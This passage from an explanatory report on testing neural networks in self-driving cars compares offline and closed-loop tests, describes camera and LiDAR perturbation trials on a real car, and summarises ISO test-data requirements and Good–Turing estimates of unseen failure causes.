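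| Network | Acceptable in both tests | Acceptable on images only | Acceptable in the closed loop only | Unacceptable in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 |
| Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 |

The two tests disagreed in 44 per cent of scenarios for Autumn and 34 per cent for Chauffeur. In one scenario, every steering error was under one degree, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

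Ul Haq and colleagues stress that a large error on the images always led to a failure in the closed loop. For Autumn, this is weak evidence, because the car failed in 46 of the 50 scenarios anyway. If someone had picked 24 scenarios at random, there would have been a 6 per cent chance that the car failed in all of them. For Chauffeur, the corresponding chance is about 0.1 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation there. The same team reached the same overall conclusions in a follow-up, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*

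In a 2023 replication, Andrea Stocco and colleagues found more support for testing on recorded images. They added a small radio-controlled car and found that the two kinds of test largely agreed if they looked at the images just before each failure and used accurate labels. Part of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from averaging the error over a whole drive, which can hide a few seconds of large error.

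A network's score on recorded images also can't reflect changes elsewhere in the car. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left a path-planning network unchanged and added software that corrected its plans. Collisions in a simulator fell from 117 to 97 over 220 routes, although the network would have scored the same on recorded images.

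### Altered camera and LiDAR data on a real car

Most of these comparisons took place in simulators. For *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove along a public street. They used 72 kinds of alteration, such as snow, blur, glare and missing laser points, at up to five levels of severity.

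The car ran two separate driving systems. In one, a neural network turned the camera image directly into a steering command. In the other, an ordinary geometric program grouped LiDAR points into obstacles, and other software planned a path around them. Neither system included a traffic-sign classifier or a lane detector, so the results apply to those components only by analogy.

Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied every alteration to a 128-second recording. They then checked whether the car's computers could make the alterations fast enough for live driving, within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a LiDAR scan. Some realistic snow simulations took more than 20 seconds per scan, so the researchers replaced the slow weather simulations with simpler approximations.

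Finally, they drove the car at 20 km/h along parts of a 450-metre street with parked cars, three bends and no lane markings. They started each alteration at its highest severity and reduced it after a failure. They made 119 runs, about one for each combination of alteration and severity they tried.

The table shows how much some of the camera alterations changed the steering command on the recording, and what happened on the street. The middle column is the typical change in steering-wheel angle at the most harmful severity, converted from the study's squared errors.

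| Alteration | Change on the recording | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | Steering too unstable to start at four of five levels |
| Raindrops | 79° | Completed the route at the highest level |
| Equalised contrast | 65° | Completed the route at the highest level, but very jerkily |
| Image compression | 49° | Oversteered at three of five levels |
| Glass-like blur | 41° | Oversteered at three of five levels |
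| Filter that keeps only fine detail | 18° | Collision near the end of the route at the highest level |

The recording was still of some use, because squared error on it had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the street across all camera alterations and severities. None of the five worst settings on the recording was among the five worst on the street, but this is weaker evidence against the recording than it seems. Each setting had only about one run, so its failure rate was usually either 0 or 100 per cent. Many settings therefore tied for worst, and the choice of five on the street was partly arbitrary.

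For the LiDAR system, the researchers measured the share of normally detected objects that the program still detected after each alteration. The car sometimes failed without a large drop in this share, and a large drop did not always make it fail.

| Alteration | Detections kept at the worst level | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 23.4% | Collisions at two of three levels |
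| Fewer laser beams | 64.6% | Collisions at two of three levels |
| Random thinning of points | 64.7% | Completed the route at the highest level |
| Noise around vehicles | 94.6% | Collisions at all three levels |
| Missing points on vehicles | 94.9% | Completed the route at the highest level |

Reducing the number of beams removed the same share of detections as random thinning, but only the reduction in beams led to a failure. Of the two alterations that left almost all detections intact, one led to a failure and the other did not. The evidence that degraded detection is not sufficient for a failure is weaker than the evidence that it is not necessary. Lambertenghi and colleagues give three examples of strongly degraded detection without a failure, but only random thinning removed a large share of detections. The other two alterations kept more than 90 per cent even at their worst.

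The researchers suspect that the timing of missed detections explains many of the failures. In successful runs, the program detected at least 94 per cent of vehicles within five metres, but it sometimes lost a vehicle for a few scans before detecting it again. The LiDAR recording contains five scans a second, so a car at 20 km/h that misses a parked vehicle in five consecutive scans travels 5.6 metres without planning around it. Five misses spread over a minute might have no effect, but they would lower the average detection rate by the same amount.

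The experiment also added a delay, because the program that put noise around vehicles took about 115 milliseconds per scan, during which the car moved 64 centimetres. This delay occurred only in the street test, so it could explain some of the gap between the two tests, but not all of it, because the car completed the route with another alteration that took just as long.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the camera network further on altered images and compared it with the original in real conditions. They drove each network three times in each of four conditions: wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops. The original completed one of its 12 runs, and the retrained network completed all 12. The improvement is too large to be luck, but 12 completed runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. All the runs took place on the street where the researchers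 had collected the training data.

### What the standards require

Clause 9.3.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets out four criteria for test data. They start from a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the dangerous situations that the function could cause or fail to prevent.

(a) Every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis must have corresponding data, for instance images of 30 signs outside schools.

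(b) The data must cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk, such as those signs at dusk, in rain and behind parked vans.

(c) For each such situation, the data must be large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely.

(d) The results must be stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case.

Criterion (d) tests local stability. Nobody can meet criterion (c) literally for camera images, and clause 9.3.6 states that preparing enough test cases for every outcome is infeasible within a development project. The report sets no minimum number of images, so engineers have to derive one from the risk reduction they need and the complexity of the operating conditions. Clause 9.3.4 links trust in a measured result to the number of test cases and a confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

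Clause 9.4.2 lets engineers sample simulated tests at random, by user profile, by importance for safety or by how much they stress the system. It also requires evidence about the simulator, including how well its results match real tests. This match has to be checked for each network. When Ul Haq and colleagues paired simulated scenes with real ones, the steering errors were similar in 97 per cent of cases for the network Autumn, but in only 69 per cent for another network, Chauffeur.

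ISO/PAS 8800 applies these ideas to cars. In ISO's final draft, clause 11 covers datasets, from their requirements to their maintenance, and clause 12 covers testing of the component and the complete system. According to Hawkins's summary of the requirements, every component test needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers must test the component both alone and within the larger system. They must also report any part of the input space where it doesn't meet its requirements.

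In Hawkins's example, engineers start from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derive a requirement that the network locate stop signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres. Two networks could both meet this requirement and miss different numbers of signs. Suppose the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles. A network that locates every sign in 95 per cent of the frames that show it would miss none of them, while one that fails on one sign in 20 in every frame would miss ten. Applying the requirement to each sign separately would distinguish the two networks.

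Hawkins combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions in one score, which must be at least 0.90. The chosen network stays above 0.90 until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. To define an operational design domain from this result, engineers would have to find out which real fog density corresponds to 0.5.

The applicable editions are ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 and ISO 21448:2022. ISO has to review a publicly available specification within three years, so the first review of ISO/PAS 8800 is due by the end of 2027. ISO and IEC have begun work on the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements.

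### Unknown triggering conditions

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, engineers can test each triggering condition and change the design. They have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances or varying simulations at random, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A simple estimate helps to judge how many surprises remain. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If engineers have investigated N failures, and f₁ of the causes have occurred exactly once, then

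P(next failure has a new cause) ≈ f₁ / N

Suppose a fleet has logged 500 misread signs with 60 different causes, 25 of which occurred only once. About 5 per cent of future misreadings (25/500) would come from causes that nobody has seen. If the fleet logged another 500 misreadings and the number of causes seen only once was still 25, the estimate would fall to 2.5 per cent. If that number doubled to 50, the estimate would stay at 5 per cent, with no sign that new causes were becoming rarer.

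### A fixed task with open inputs

Supporters of narrow components can point out that a fixed task makes testing much easier, because a person can usually give a sign image its one correct label in seconds.

Critics reply that the set of possible images is still open-ended, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of it. Tuncali and colleagues write that characterising a network's behaviour is, in some ways, as hard as characterising its training data.

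The number of possible images doesn't affect the limit of 3/n. A random sample of 3 million signs supports the same limit on the error rate whether the camera could record a billion different images or a number with 16,000 digits. Statistical predictability depends instead on whether the sample represents the roads where the car will drive. The number of possible images is a much stronger objection to claims that failures are foreseeable, because an error rate of one in a million doesn't identify which signs the network will get wrong.

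Distribution shift makes even a representative sample out of date, and the Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next 500 failures will come from the same mix of roads and weather as the last 500. Manufacturers therefore need to keep collecting and checking images after approval, and to compare the error rate in use with the rate they claimed.
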